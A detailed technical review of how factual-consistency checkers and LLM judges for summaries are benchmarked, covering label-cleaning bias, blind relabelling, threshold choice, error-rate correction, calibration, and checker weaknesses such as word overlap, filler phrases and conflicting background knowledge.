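Llama 3.1 8B ranks last on ClearFacts but scores higher than o1 on GrayFacts, where MiniCheck ranks first. Seo and colleagues scored GrayFacts with the original labels, and they suspect the order is odd because the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently.

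A simpler explanation is how GrayFacts selected its claims. A claim could enter only if at least one of four strong judges had disagreed with its label, so judges that resemble those four are bound to do badly. A weak judge does slightly better because its verdicts resemble theirs less. Strict judges also have an advantage, because 139 of the 159 labels are "unsupported". A program that rejected every claim would score 46.6, well above MiniCheck's 30.9. The GrayFacts scores are therefore useless as a measure of accuracy, though the share of claims that each model accepts is a fair guide to its strictness.

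Leaving ambiguous claims out of the test is a choice too, and it affects the result. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, faces a similar problem with tests that sometimes return an unclear result. In guidance from 2007 it warns that discarding those results is likely to bias the estimate, and suggests counting them all as positive, then all as negative. Doing the same with the ambiguous claims gives roughly these accuracies:

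| Treatment of the 159 ambiguous claims | o1 | MiniCheck | o1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 85% | 81% | 4 points |
| Counted as supported | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| Counted as unsupported | 79% | 78% | 1 point |

These figures use macro F1 in place of plain accuracy, which is close enough when the labels are nearly balanced. o1 leads in every row, but the two are practically tied in the last one, which is the relevant row for a user who wants to block anything doubtful.

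### Errors that nobody looked for

A more basic objection to the cleaning is that people inspected a label only if a language model had disputed it. If a label was wrong and all four judges agreed with it, the error remained, and any other judge that makes the same mistake is still marked correct.

Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against it. In the FDA's example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect reference test is then used on the nine disagreements and agrees with the new test on eight. After the older test's results are corrected to match, the new test appears to be right for 219 patients, or 99.5%. It is actually right for 212, or 96.4%, because both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, and nobody rechecked those. This procedure can only raise agreement, and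 would do so even if coin flips settled the disagreements.

In ClearFacts, the LLM judges correspond to the new test and the human labels to the old one. Nobody reread the other 1,405 claims. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be mislabelled, but say they found few such cases in preliminary experiments.

Their safeguard was to leave the four judges that had flagged the labels out of the ranking above. This stops a judge from earning points through its own objections, but it leaves several other routes open:

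- o1 comes from the same company as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and two of the ranked Llama models are close relatives of Llama 3.1 405B. Related models probably share some blind spots.
- The ranked judges used the same lenient prompt as the four that flagged the labels, so they share its standard of support even when the models are unrelated. MiniCheck has no such prompt.
- Nobody inspected a label because MiniCheck disputed it. If MiniCheck alone noticed an annotator's mistake, it still loses the point.
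- The readers saw the model's reasoning before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT when unsure, though not to trust it fully.

Undetected errors in just 2.4% of the uninspected labels could account for o1's lead over MiniCheck. The lead is 4.2 points, or about 67 claims. Each wrong label that matches o1's answer but not MiniCheck's widens the gap by two claims, because o1 is wrongly marked correct and MiniCheck is wrongly marked incorrect. Correcting 34 such labels would therefore erase the lead. However, errors favouring o1 would have to outnumber those favouring MiniCheck by 34, and there is no direct evidence that they do.

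The best reply to the objection comes from the scores on the original labels, which no language model had influenced through the cleaning. On the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, macro F1 was as follows:

| Model | Original labels | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| o1, nine examples in the prompt | 84.6 | 90.9 |
| MiniCheck | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| o1, no examples | 77.3 | 85.4 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. Cleaning the labels cuts o1's deficit from 4.3 points to 1.3 when it is given no examples, and widens its lead from 3.0 points to 4.2 when it is given them. With examples, o1 also led by 3 to 16 points on the original labels of the three added datasets.

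A well-prompted large judge can beat MiniCheck on either the original or the corrected labels, but the correction changes the size of the lead and the number of judges that have one. With examples in the prompt, 5 of the 12 judges beat MiniCheck on the original labels of the eleven datasets, compared with 8 on the corrected ones.

### When people see the model's reasons

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar procedure to two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each checked every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words they found. Two of the authors then reviewed cases where the two models and the human label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C but only the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

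| Who disagreed with the human label | Adjudicators sided with the model, QAGS-C | Adjudicators sided with the model, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 (75%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Gemini's lead grew from under 2 points to 6, so relabelling can change a comparison between two LLM judges as well.

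For SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues estimate gains of 2.3 points for GPT-5 Mini and 3.8 for Gemini, assuming that reviewing the other 142 cases would have had the same results as the reviews they did. But under that assumption, their published counts give gains of about 6 and 11 points, so the QAGS-C results are more dependable.

The adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons from the start. A specific reason with a quotation attached draws attention to an error that an annotator missed, but it can also lead a reader to accept a doubtful objection. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may have influenced the decisions. They settled remaining disagreements by a five-way vote in which each model had one vote, so a model could help set the label used to grade it.

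The corrections in this study raised the share of unfaithful summaries from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval, whereas those in ClearFacts lowered it. The prompts probably explain part of this difference. Atasoy and colleagues told the models to flag anything the article didn't support, and a strict prompt like that mainly turns up errors that annotators missed. The judges behind ClearFacts accepted whatever the source strongly implied, and a more lenient prompt mainly turns up claims that annotators rejected too readily.

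When Zhang and colleagues reread summaries that people had labelled faithful, they also found the kind of mistakes that a judge with a lenient prompt tends to miss. In the non-CNN part of AggreFact, 22 of the 28 sentences they reread were unfaithful. All five of their judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in that part, but in only 2% of those in the CNN part, so the direction of the labelling errors also varies between datasets.

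### When people don't see them

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues came closer to a blind test in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). They took 160 examples from each of four datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. They used GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, to flag examples where the models' labels differed from the original ones. Two of the authors then relabelled the flagged examples in random order, without seeing either the original or the models' labels.

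The models disagreed with about 63 of the 160 summary labels, and the blind readers judged about 27 of those labels wrong. Across all four datasets, the readers agreed with the models in fewer than half of the disputed cases. Atasoy and colleagues found much higher rates, 71% and 87%, when both models disagreed with the label. The later study used newer models and different datasets, so hiding the reasons from the readers may explain only part of the gap.

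The new labels changed the ranking. GPT-4 moved from third to first of nine models, with its AUROC rising from 0.81 to 0.93. A DeBERTa model trained on the original labels of the same four datasets fell from second to eighth, with its AUROC dropping from 0.84 to 0.80. GPT-4's gain is suspect because it had helped to flag the labels, but GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral had not helped and gained about as much.

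Nahum and colleagues suggest that the DeBERTa model had learned the annotators' mistakes during training and lost credit for repeating them when the labels were corrected. The same could happen to any checker trained on the training portion of the dataset used to test it, such as HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth. This explains MiniCheck's fall less well, because MiniCheck was trained on ANLI and synthetic examples.

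This study hid the labels but still reviewed only disputed cases. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review of methods for medical tests, describes designs that also recheck some cases on which the tests agreed, but concludes that it is still unclear whether these designs remove the bias.

### What a blind relabelling would need

Relabelling only the claims on which two checkers disagree is enough to determine which is more accurate. When the checkers agree, a wrong label raises or lowers both scores equally, so the gap in accuracy stays the same. This selection treats both checkers alike, unlike the cleaning of ClearFacts, because a claim is included whichever checker disagrees with the original label.

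If MiniCheck and o1 differ on 15% to 20% of the ClearFacts claims, one reader would need 16 to 21 hours to reread those 240 to 320 claims at four minutes each. The disputed claims in GrayFacts should be added, and scores should be reported both ways for any that remain unclear.

The readers should not see the original label, the checkers' verdicts or their reasons, and no model's output should count towards the result. The readers also need a written rule for what counts as support, covering inference, background knowledge and rounding. Valjakka and colleagues showed how much labels can change when the rule changes. Without a written rule, the readers might simply replace the annotators' standard with their own.

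Two people should read each claim independently and then discuss their differences. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, agreement between readers rose from 76% to 93% after they did this. Of the labels that changed, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one reader had spotted an error that the other had missed.

Measuring a checker's accuracy, rather than only whether it is better than another checker, also requires a random sample that includes undisputed claims. Zhang and colleagues drew such a sample for their own judges, taking 25 summaries from each of four benchmarks, with 492 sentences in all. The annotator saw neither the benchmark labels nor the judges' verdicts and could mark a sentence as unclear. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark.

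## Setting thresholds and estimating error rates

Even with perfect labels, a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a checker accepts too many unfaithful summaries or rejects too many faithful ones. Two checkers with these opposite faults can have the same balanced accuracy. The difference matters when people use the verdicts to block summaries or to report how often a summariser makes errors.

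### Equal scores, different mistakes

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran two LLM judges and three versions of MiniCheck on the validation split of LLM-AggreFact. They kept the four parts of RAGTruth separate, which gave them 14 datasets, and used a threshold of 0.5. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% and rejected 67%. Their balanced accuracies were similar, at 61% and 60%.

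Six of the 14 datasets consist of summaries, and the table gives simple averages of the published results for those six. The last column shows the average gap between the share of claims that a checker rejected and the share that people had labelled unsupported, with the gap calculated separately for each model that wrote summaries.

| Checker | Kind | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Average gap in error rate |
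|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Judge | 91% | 58% | 74.9% | 4.1 points |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Checker | 89% | 57% | 73.2% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Judge | 84% | 57% | 70.7% | 6.1 points |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | Checker | 85% | 56% | 70.5% | 6.3 points |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | Checker | 77% | 64% | 70.7% | 11.2 points |

The last three are tied on balanced accuracy, but the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck is stricter, and its error rates are off by almost twice as much. Whether a model is a judge or a specialised checker makes little difference here. The two strongest models do equally well, and so do GPT-3.5 and the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck.

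Checkers with similar scores also reject different claims. Godbole and Jia measured what share of the claims rejected by GPT-4-turbo or Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were rejected by both. The share was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. (If two checkers reject equally many claims, 50% means that they share two thirds of them.) Agreement was lower on datasets with few unsupported claims, probably because most rejections there are false alarms and the two checkers raise different ones. A developer who uses one checker to study a summariser's errors will therefore see a different selection of errors than another checker would have shown.

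### From verdicts to an error rate

Suppose a summariser writes 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are unsupported. A checker accepts 85% of the supported sentences and rejects 70% of the unsupported ones. It therefore rejects 70 unsupported sentences and 135 supported ones, or 205 in all. Counting every rejection as an error gives an error rate of 20.5%, about twice the true 10%, and about two thirds of the rejected sentences are in fact supported.

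In general, if *e* is the true error rate, the share of claims that a checker rejects is

*q* = *e* × TNR + (1 − *e*) × (1 − TPR),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The estimate is right only when the missed errors and the false alarms are equal in number, which happens at

*e* = (1 − TPR) / [(1 − TPR) + (1 − TNR)].

For the checker in the example, this is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.30), or 33%. The checker overstates any error rate below 33% and understates any above it. As summarisers improve, a checker with fixed accuracy will overstate their error rates more and more.

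One checker can overestimate the error rate of a set of summaries while another underestimates it. On the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4-turbo accepted 96% of supported claims but rejected only 41% of unsupported ones, so its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out when about 6% of claims are unsupported. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck accepted 75% and rejected 63%, so its break-even point is 40%. Human annotators labelled about a fifth of the claims unsupported, so GPT-4-turbo underestimates the error rate and MiniCheck overestimates it.

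Godbole and Jia show the effect on headroom, their term for the best system's error rate, which indicates how much room a benchmark leaves for improvement. Headroom on these interview summaries is 18.6% using human labels, 6.3% using GPT-4-turbo's labels and 29.7% using MiniCheck's, although the two models' balanced accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. A researcher relying on GPT-4-turbo might conclude that the task is nearly solved.

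The gap widens when sentence verdicts are combined into summary verdicts. Suppose the summariser in the example writes five-sentence summaries, and that its errors and the checker's errors are all independent. Then 41% of summaries contain at least one unsupported sentence (1 − 0.90⁵), but the checker rejects 68% of them (1 − 0.795⁵). Out of 1,000 summaries:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
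|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless summaries | 262 | 328 | 590 |
| Summaries with an error | 56 | 354 | 410 |

The checker catches 86% of flawed summaries, compared with 70% of flawed sentences. Part of the 86% is luck, since the checker rejects some flawed summaries only because it wrongly flags a good sentence. It also rejects more than half of the flawless summaries.

The measured results follow the same pattern. On the interview data, GPT-4-turbo underestimated a summarisation system's error rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for claims and 29.8 for summaries. People found an error in 49% of the summaries from the system with the 29.8-point gap, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% and the RoBERTa MiniCheck flagged 79%.

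### Comparing two summarisers

If the bias in the estimated error rate were the same for every summariser, the checker would still rank them correctly. However, it would multiply the differences between them by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.55 in the example, so a true gap of 4 points would appear as 2.2. Because of the smaller gap and the noise from false alarms, detecting the difference would take about six times as many claims as with perfect verdicts.

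The bias in a checker's estimated error rate varies between summarisers. In a RAGTruth set of answers to search questions, people judged 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's claims and 8.4% of Mistral 7B's unsupported. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck rejected 32.3% of Llama's claims and 26.2% of Mistral's, reversing the human ranking of the two models.

Such outright reversals are rare. Godbole and Jia tested pairs of systems for statistically significant differences and counted a pair as misordered if only the checker or only the human labels showed a difference. Over the eight datasets with enough systems, GPT-4-turbo misordered 26% of pairs on average. The published average for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is 20%, though its results on the individual datasets average closer to 23%. A checker that never found a difference would misorder about 48%.

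Many of these mistakes are failures to detect a difference. On meeting summaries, the human labels show significant differences for 5 of 15 pairs of systems. GPT-4-turbo found two of the five and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found none. On interview summaries, the labels show none, but GPT-4-turbo reported five because it rated one system far above the others. When a checker finds a significant difference between two systems, that is decent evidence of a real one, but it is still worth checking some of the claims behind it.

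### Correcting the estimate

If a checker's TPR and TNR are known, the formula for *q* can be solved for the true error rate:

*e* = [*q* − (1 − TPR)] / (TPR + TNR − 1).

In the example this gives (0.205 − 0.15)/0.55 = 0.10, the correct answer. (*Verify with Caution* treats "unsupported" as the positive label in its version, so the two rates swap names.)

The correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, so it is unreliable when that quantity is small. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both have a balanced accuracy of about 60%, which makes the denominator about 0.2 and multiplies any error in the numerator by about five. For a checker no better than guessing, the denominator is zero and the correction is undefined. The result can also be negative, in which case the usual practice is to report zero.

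TPR and TNR have to be estimated from labelled claims, and a checker's rates on one system's output may not hold for another's. On the same search questions, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 8.0% of GPT-3.5's claims and 26.2% of Llama 2 70B's, although people found only 1.9% and 3.6% of them unsupported. The checker therefore wrongly rejected at most about 8% of GPT-3.5's supported claims but at least 23% of Llama's. The rates also depend on how closely a summary copies the wording of its source and on whether the checker reads the source in chunks.

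Even a modest shift in the checker's error rates can make the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one. If the checker in the example accepts 90% of a new summariser's supported claims instead of 85%, it rejects 16% of all claims. Correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 1.8%, which is further from the true 10% than the uncorrected 16%.

Labelled samples also tend to contain few unsupported claims. A sample of 200 claims with a 10% error rate has only about 20, which leaves the TNR uncertain by 10 points either way. Uncertainty in the TPR adds even more error to the corrected estimate, because it applies to the other 90% of claims. Together they give the estimate a standard error of nearly 5 points. If the 200 claims came from the summariser under test, counting the errors among them would give a standard error of about 2 points without a checker. The correction is therefore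 useful mainly for reusing old labels on new systems, where the TPR and TNR are also most likely to have changed.

### Choosing a threshold

If a checker returns scores, users can also change its estimates by moving the threshold above which it accepts a claim. Raising the threshold makes the checker reject more claims, both good and bad. To tune it, a user tries many values on labelled claims, keeps the one that does best on a chosen measure and applies it to new claims.

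In tests by MiniCheck's developers, tuning the threshold separately for each of the ten original LLM-AggreFact datasets had these effects on average balanced accuracy:

| Checker | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (version with extra training) | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 69.4% | 2.9 |
| SummaC (version without extra training) | 67.9% | 70.4% | 2.5 |
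| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 72.7% | 73.7% | 1.0 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 0.4 |

GPT-4 scored 75.3% in the same tests without tuning. Tuning AlignScore's threshold narrowed its gap with GPT-4 from 4.9 points to 3.1. Most of that gain came from the CNN summaries, where its score rose from 52.4% to 62.6%. At the default threshold, AlignScore accepted 93% of the unsupported CNN summaries in the validation data that Godbole and Jia used. But tuning lowered its score on the XSum news summaries from 71.4% to 69.6%, so a threshold chosen on one sample can work less well on another.

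The best threshold for sorting claims is usually a poor one for estimating an error rate. If a higher threshold changes the example checker's TPR from 85% to 75% and its TNR from 70% to 85%, balanced accuracy rises from 77.5% to 80%, but the checker rejects 31% of claims when only 10% are unsupported. Balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much total weight as all the supported ones, so a threshold that catches more unsupported claims can score higher even if it also rejects many supported ones.

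For estimating an error rate, a better threshold is the one at which the checker misses as many errors as it raises false alarms on the labelled claims. A lower threshold might give the example checker a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 55%. It would then miss 45 errors and raise 45 false alarms, so its estimate would be exactly 10%, even though its balanced accuracy would drop to 75%.

Godbole and Jia compared these methods using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth. They used the labels for one of six systems to set the threshold or the correction, then estimated the error rates of the other five. They repeated this with each system as the labelled one. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

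| Data | No adjustment | Correction formula | Threshold tuned for the error rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for the error rate gave the best estimates on all four, while tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. Overall, the correction formula helped only on the search questions. It did worst when the system that supplied the labels made few errors. GPT-3.5's summaries of CNN articles had 0.8% unsupported claims, and using GPT-3.5 as the source gave an average gap of 65.6 points, compared with 4.5 without adjustment. Godbole and Jia advise against using the best system as the source. With Llama or Mistral models as the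 source, the correction reduced the gap on the CNN summaries to about 2 points, but on the recent news it made the estimates worse whichever system supplied the labels.

When a threshold is tuned to estimate the error rate, misses and false alarms cancel out only if the system under test has an error rate close to that of the labelled sample. At the lower threshold above, a summariser with 30% unsupported claims would appear to have 20%. The labelled summaries should therefore come from a system that makes errors about as often as the systems under test.

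Someone who blocks doubtful sentences can set the threshold by cost instead. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is supported. Accepting it risks letting an error through, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × M, where M is the cost of a missed error. Rejecting it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of *p* × F. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > M / (M + F).

If missing an error is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, a summary should be flagged when the checker gives it less than a 0.9 probability of being faithful. This threshold works without any tuning, but only if the checker's scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of the summaries scored 0.9 are faithful.

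### Whether the scores are real probabilities

A checker is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims that it scores at 0.9 are supported, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the claims into bins by score, often ten of them, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of claims in that bin that are actually supported:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |average score − share supported|.

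Suppose a checker gives 60 claims a score of 0.95 and 40 claims a score of 0.10. If 85% of the first group and 30% of the second are supported, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

A checker can have a low ECE without distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. For example, a program that scores every claim at 0.9 has an ECE of zero on a set where 90% of the claims are supported. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but it does not measure calibration, since halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged.

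According to MiniCheck's developers, most scores from AlignScore and the early MiniCheck models are close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. This clustering hurts calibration when a checker is wrong a quarter of the time, because many of its mistakes then have scores that imply near certainty.

An LLM judge's token probabilities also give a score. If they are unavailable, the user can prompt the judge for its confidence in words or as a percentage, but that answer is generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

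Some evidence suggests that token probabilities carry useful information about faithfulness. In *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025), an LLM judge compared points from dialogue summaries with summaries written by people. A score based on token probabilities correlated with human ratings at 0.58, against 0.47 for the judge's own five-step rating. On short answers to factual questions, though, the judge's own rating did better, at 0.82 against 0.73. Human ratings covered only about 100 examples per task, and a high correlation doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being faithful.

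### A model trained for calibration

The company TypeSafe trained a model called Jev to answer questions about a text with calibrated probabilities instead of generated text. Jev takes questions in ordinary language, as an LLM judge does, but returns a score like a specialised checker. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks of AI misbehaviour, six of which concern unsupported claims.

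Jev reached a balanced accuracy of 71% and 78% on two samples of 150 claims from LLM-AggreFact with a general yes-or-no question. It reached 80% on 300 summaries from SummEdits, a dataset with errors introduced by deliberate edits.

Its probabilities look well calibrated when all the benchmarks are pooled, with an ECE of 0.047, but the median ECE within single benchmarks is 0.168. A perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074, because small samples produce some calibration error by chance. On the eight benchmarks whose labels Guo and colleagues consider validated, three of which are about faithfulness, the median is 0.114, against 0.059 expected by chance.

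Pooling benchmarks hides calibration errors that cancel out. If a model gives an average failure probability of 0.3 on each of two benchmarks whose true failure rates are 0.2 and 0.4, it is wrong on both but looks right on the combined data. Jev has this problem. It ranks cases well within most benchmarks, but its average probability on a benchmark is typically about 12 percentage points away from the true failure rate. The pooled figure is of little use to someone who checks one kind of summary, because they need calibration on that kind.

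Calibration measured with one prompt may not hold for another, even with the same model. Jev's probabilities were too close to the middle when it answered a plain yes-or-no question, but too extreme when it chose between "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

Guo and colleagues recommend fitting Jev's threshold on ten labelled cases. Doing so raised the median F1 for detecting failures from 0.71 to 0.79 over 31 benchmarks, but the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On the validated ones, which include the LLM-AggreFact samples and SummEdits, it lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labelled cases are therefore too few to justify moving a threshold for faithfulness.

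No published study seems to compare the calibration of an LLM judge with that of a checker such as MiniCheck or AlignScore on the same faithfulness data. The closest evidence concerns whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests. On 1,360 human-labelled responses, GPT-4o-mini as a judge was slightly better calibrated than Jev (ECE of 0.045 against 0.062), but Jev ranked the responses better (AUROC of 0.97 against 0.93). The judge was also overconfident in its highest and lowest scores. These results give no general reason to trust one kind of system's probabilities more than the other's.

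A change in the share of supported claims is enough to make a checker miscalibrated. Suppose a checker is well calibrated on data with equal numbers of both labels and gives a claim a score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. In summaries where 90% of sentences are supported, the starting odds are 9 to 1 instead of even, so the same evidence implies odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. Without this adjustment, the checker's score is too low. The same effect may contribute to MiniCheck's overestimates, since about half of its synthetic training examples are unsupported.

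The adjustment requires knowing the true share of supported claims, which is often what the user wants to find out. Guo and colleagues tried to infer the failure rate from Jev's scores, using a standard method that needs no labels. Median F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.69 with one starting guess and to 0.57 with another.

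## What misleads each kind of checker

Changing the threshold doesn't help if a checker's score depends on something other than whether the source supports the summary. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested five specialised checkers and one LLM judge for this problem. Most of the specialised checkers gave different scores when a summary was reworded without changing its facts. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave much steadier scores, but it sometimes relied on knowledge from its training instead of the source.

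### Word overlap

Both kinds of checker make more mistakes when a false claim copies the source closely or a true one paraphrases it heavily. Godbole and Jia measured copying with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the source. If the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets", the false claim "The Knicks beat the Bucks" scores 0.75 because three of its four two-word sequences are in the source. The true claim "The Rockets lost to the Knicks" scores only 0.40.

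Researchers sorted the claims in LLM-AggreFact into five groups by their overlap with the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also rejected many supported claims with low overlap. The pattern held for both GPT judges and all three versions of MiniCheck.

The training data may be one cause. In entailment datasets, a statement that shares most of its words with a text usually follows from it, and *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) argues that language models learn to use this overlap as a shortcut. Errors in copied text also tend to be small, such as one changed name, and people miss those too. Either way, anyone who spot-checks accepted sentences should include some that copy the source almost word for word.

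Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from surface features alone, including the two-word sequences and names a summary shared with its source, its proportion of new words, and how much shorter it was than the source. They called a summary easy if the network predicted its label correctly and confidently, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. All six checkers were best at ranking easy summaries. On hard ones, the performance of SummaC and QuestEval, an older checker based on question answering, dropped sharply. MiniCheck, GPT-4o-mini and UniEval, a checker that asks a trained language model yes-or-no questions, declined less.

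Part of the drop probably comes from wrong labels, which are concentrated in the hard group because the network is marked wrong when it correctly judges a mislabelled summary. Suppose 7% of labels are wrong, about the rate in the sample behind ClearFacts, and the network judges 80% of summaries correctly. If these errors are independent, the label is wrong in about 23% of the cases where it disagrees with the network. Even a perfect checker would score worse on those cases, so differences between checkers on hard summaries are more informative than the drop.

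Some judges do more than count shared words. Vasava and Jiang ran two judges, Themis and Prometheus, on correct and altered summaries, then copied internal values from the correct summary's run into the altered one's to see which values restored the original rating. When the alteration was a swapped name or number, those values were concentrated at the changed word, in a pattern that suggests the judges were comparing the summary with the article.

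### Corrections and harmless rewording

A good checker should raise a summary's score when someone corrects an error and leave it unchanged when someone only rewords the summary. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries in which people had corrected errors with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries without changing the facts, for example by paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms or reordering sentences.

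GPT-4o-mini came closest to the ideal, as it consistently scored corrected summaries higher and its scores changed little after rewording. AlignScore, UniEval and SummaC were too sensitive to rewording, and some checkers' scores changed more after superficial changes than after corrections. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections.

MiniCheck and UniEval had particular trouble with negation. Rewording a summary to use negation often lowered its score, even when the meaning stayed the same. For example, one summary contained the sentence "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day", which was reworded to say that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought.

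The comparison is somewhat unfair to checkers that average sentence scores. A correction usually affects one sentence, so in a five-sentence summary it can raise the average by at most 0.2, whereas a paraphrase can affect every sentence. The rewriting may also have introduced some real errors, since Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample. Such errors would have affected GPT-4o-mini's scores too, but GPT-4o-mini may process the new versions more easily because an OpenAI model wrote them.

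### Filler that raises the score

Ramprasad and Wallace also found that sentences with no content could raise a summary's score. They searched the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for unusually common two-word phrases, which led them to the fragment "The document discusses". They tested this fragment and a sentence claiming that the summary agrees with the document, each on its own and at the end of real summaries.

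SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding the phrases to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors, and often more than replacing a small summariser with GPT-4 or Gemini. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed.

The paper gives some hand-picked examples. The last column, calculated here, is the plain average of the scores for the summary and the filler.

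| Checker | Summary | Filler alone | Summary with filler | Average of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score matches the average, so averaging alone could explain the increase. The SummaC and AlignScore scores rise more than averaging would explain, so something else must contribute. At a threshold of 0.5, adding the filler turns a rejection into an acceptance for every checker in the table except MiniCheck, whose score stays just below the threshold.

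Filler hides a bad sentence by raising the summary's overall score, though accepting it is not a serious mistake in itself because it contains nothing for the source to support. Using the lowest sentence score as the summary's score prevents this, because an extra sentence can then never raise the result. In these tests, most of the specialised checkers also gave a flawed summary a much higher score when an accurate but irrelevant sentence from the source was added, and the same rule prevents that.

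Language models often write phrases like "the document discusses" in ordinary summaries, so one summariser can score higher than another through style alone, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

### Sources that contradict common knowledge

An LLM judge has a different weakness, because its training data may include facts that are missing from the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs each true claim from Wikipedia with a false version and an altered article that supports the false version. This gives four combinations of claim and article, shown here with an invented example.

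| Source | Summary | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | It is in Paris | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | It is in Rome | Unsupported |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | It is in Rome | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | It is in Paris | Unsupported |

A judge that uses only the source should separate supported from unsupported summaries equally well whether the source is ordinary or has been altered to be false. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two summaries were significantly closer together with altered sources. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases with altered sources, compared with 0.2% with ordinary ones.

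That is about 15 times as many mistakes, but the judge still ranked the two summaries correctly about 97% of the time. That 97% doesn't measure how often the judge would accept a true but unsupported summary, since a summary can rank below the other one and still pass the threshold. The effect is probably small for ordinary news articles, which seldom contradict common knowledge. It matters more for fiction, recently changed facts and documents that contain misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues found that summarisers sometimes correct such sources without saying so, and a judge with the same background knowledge may accept the correction.

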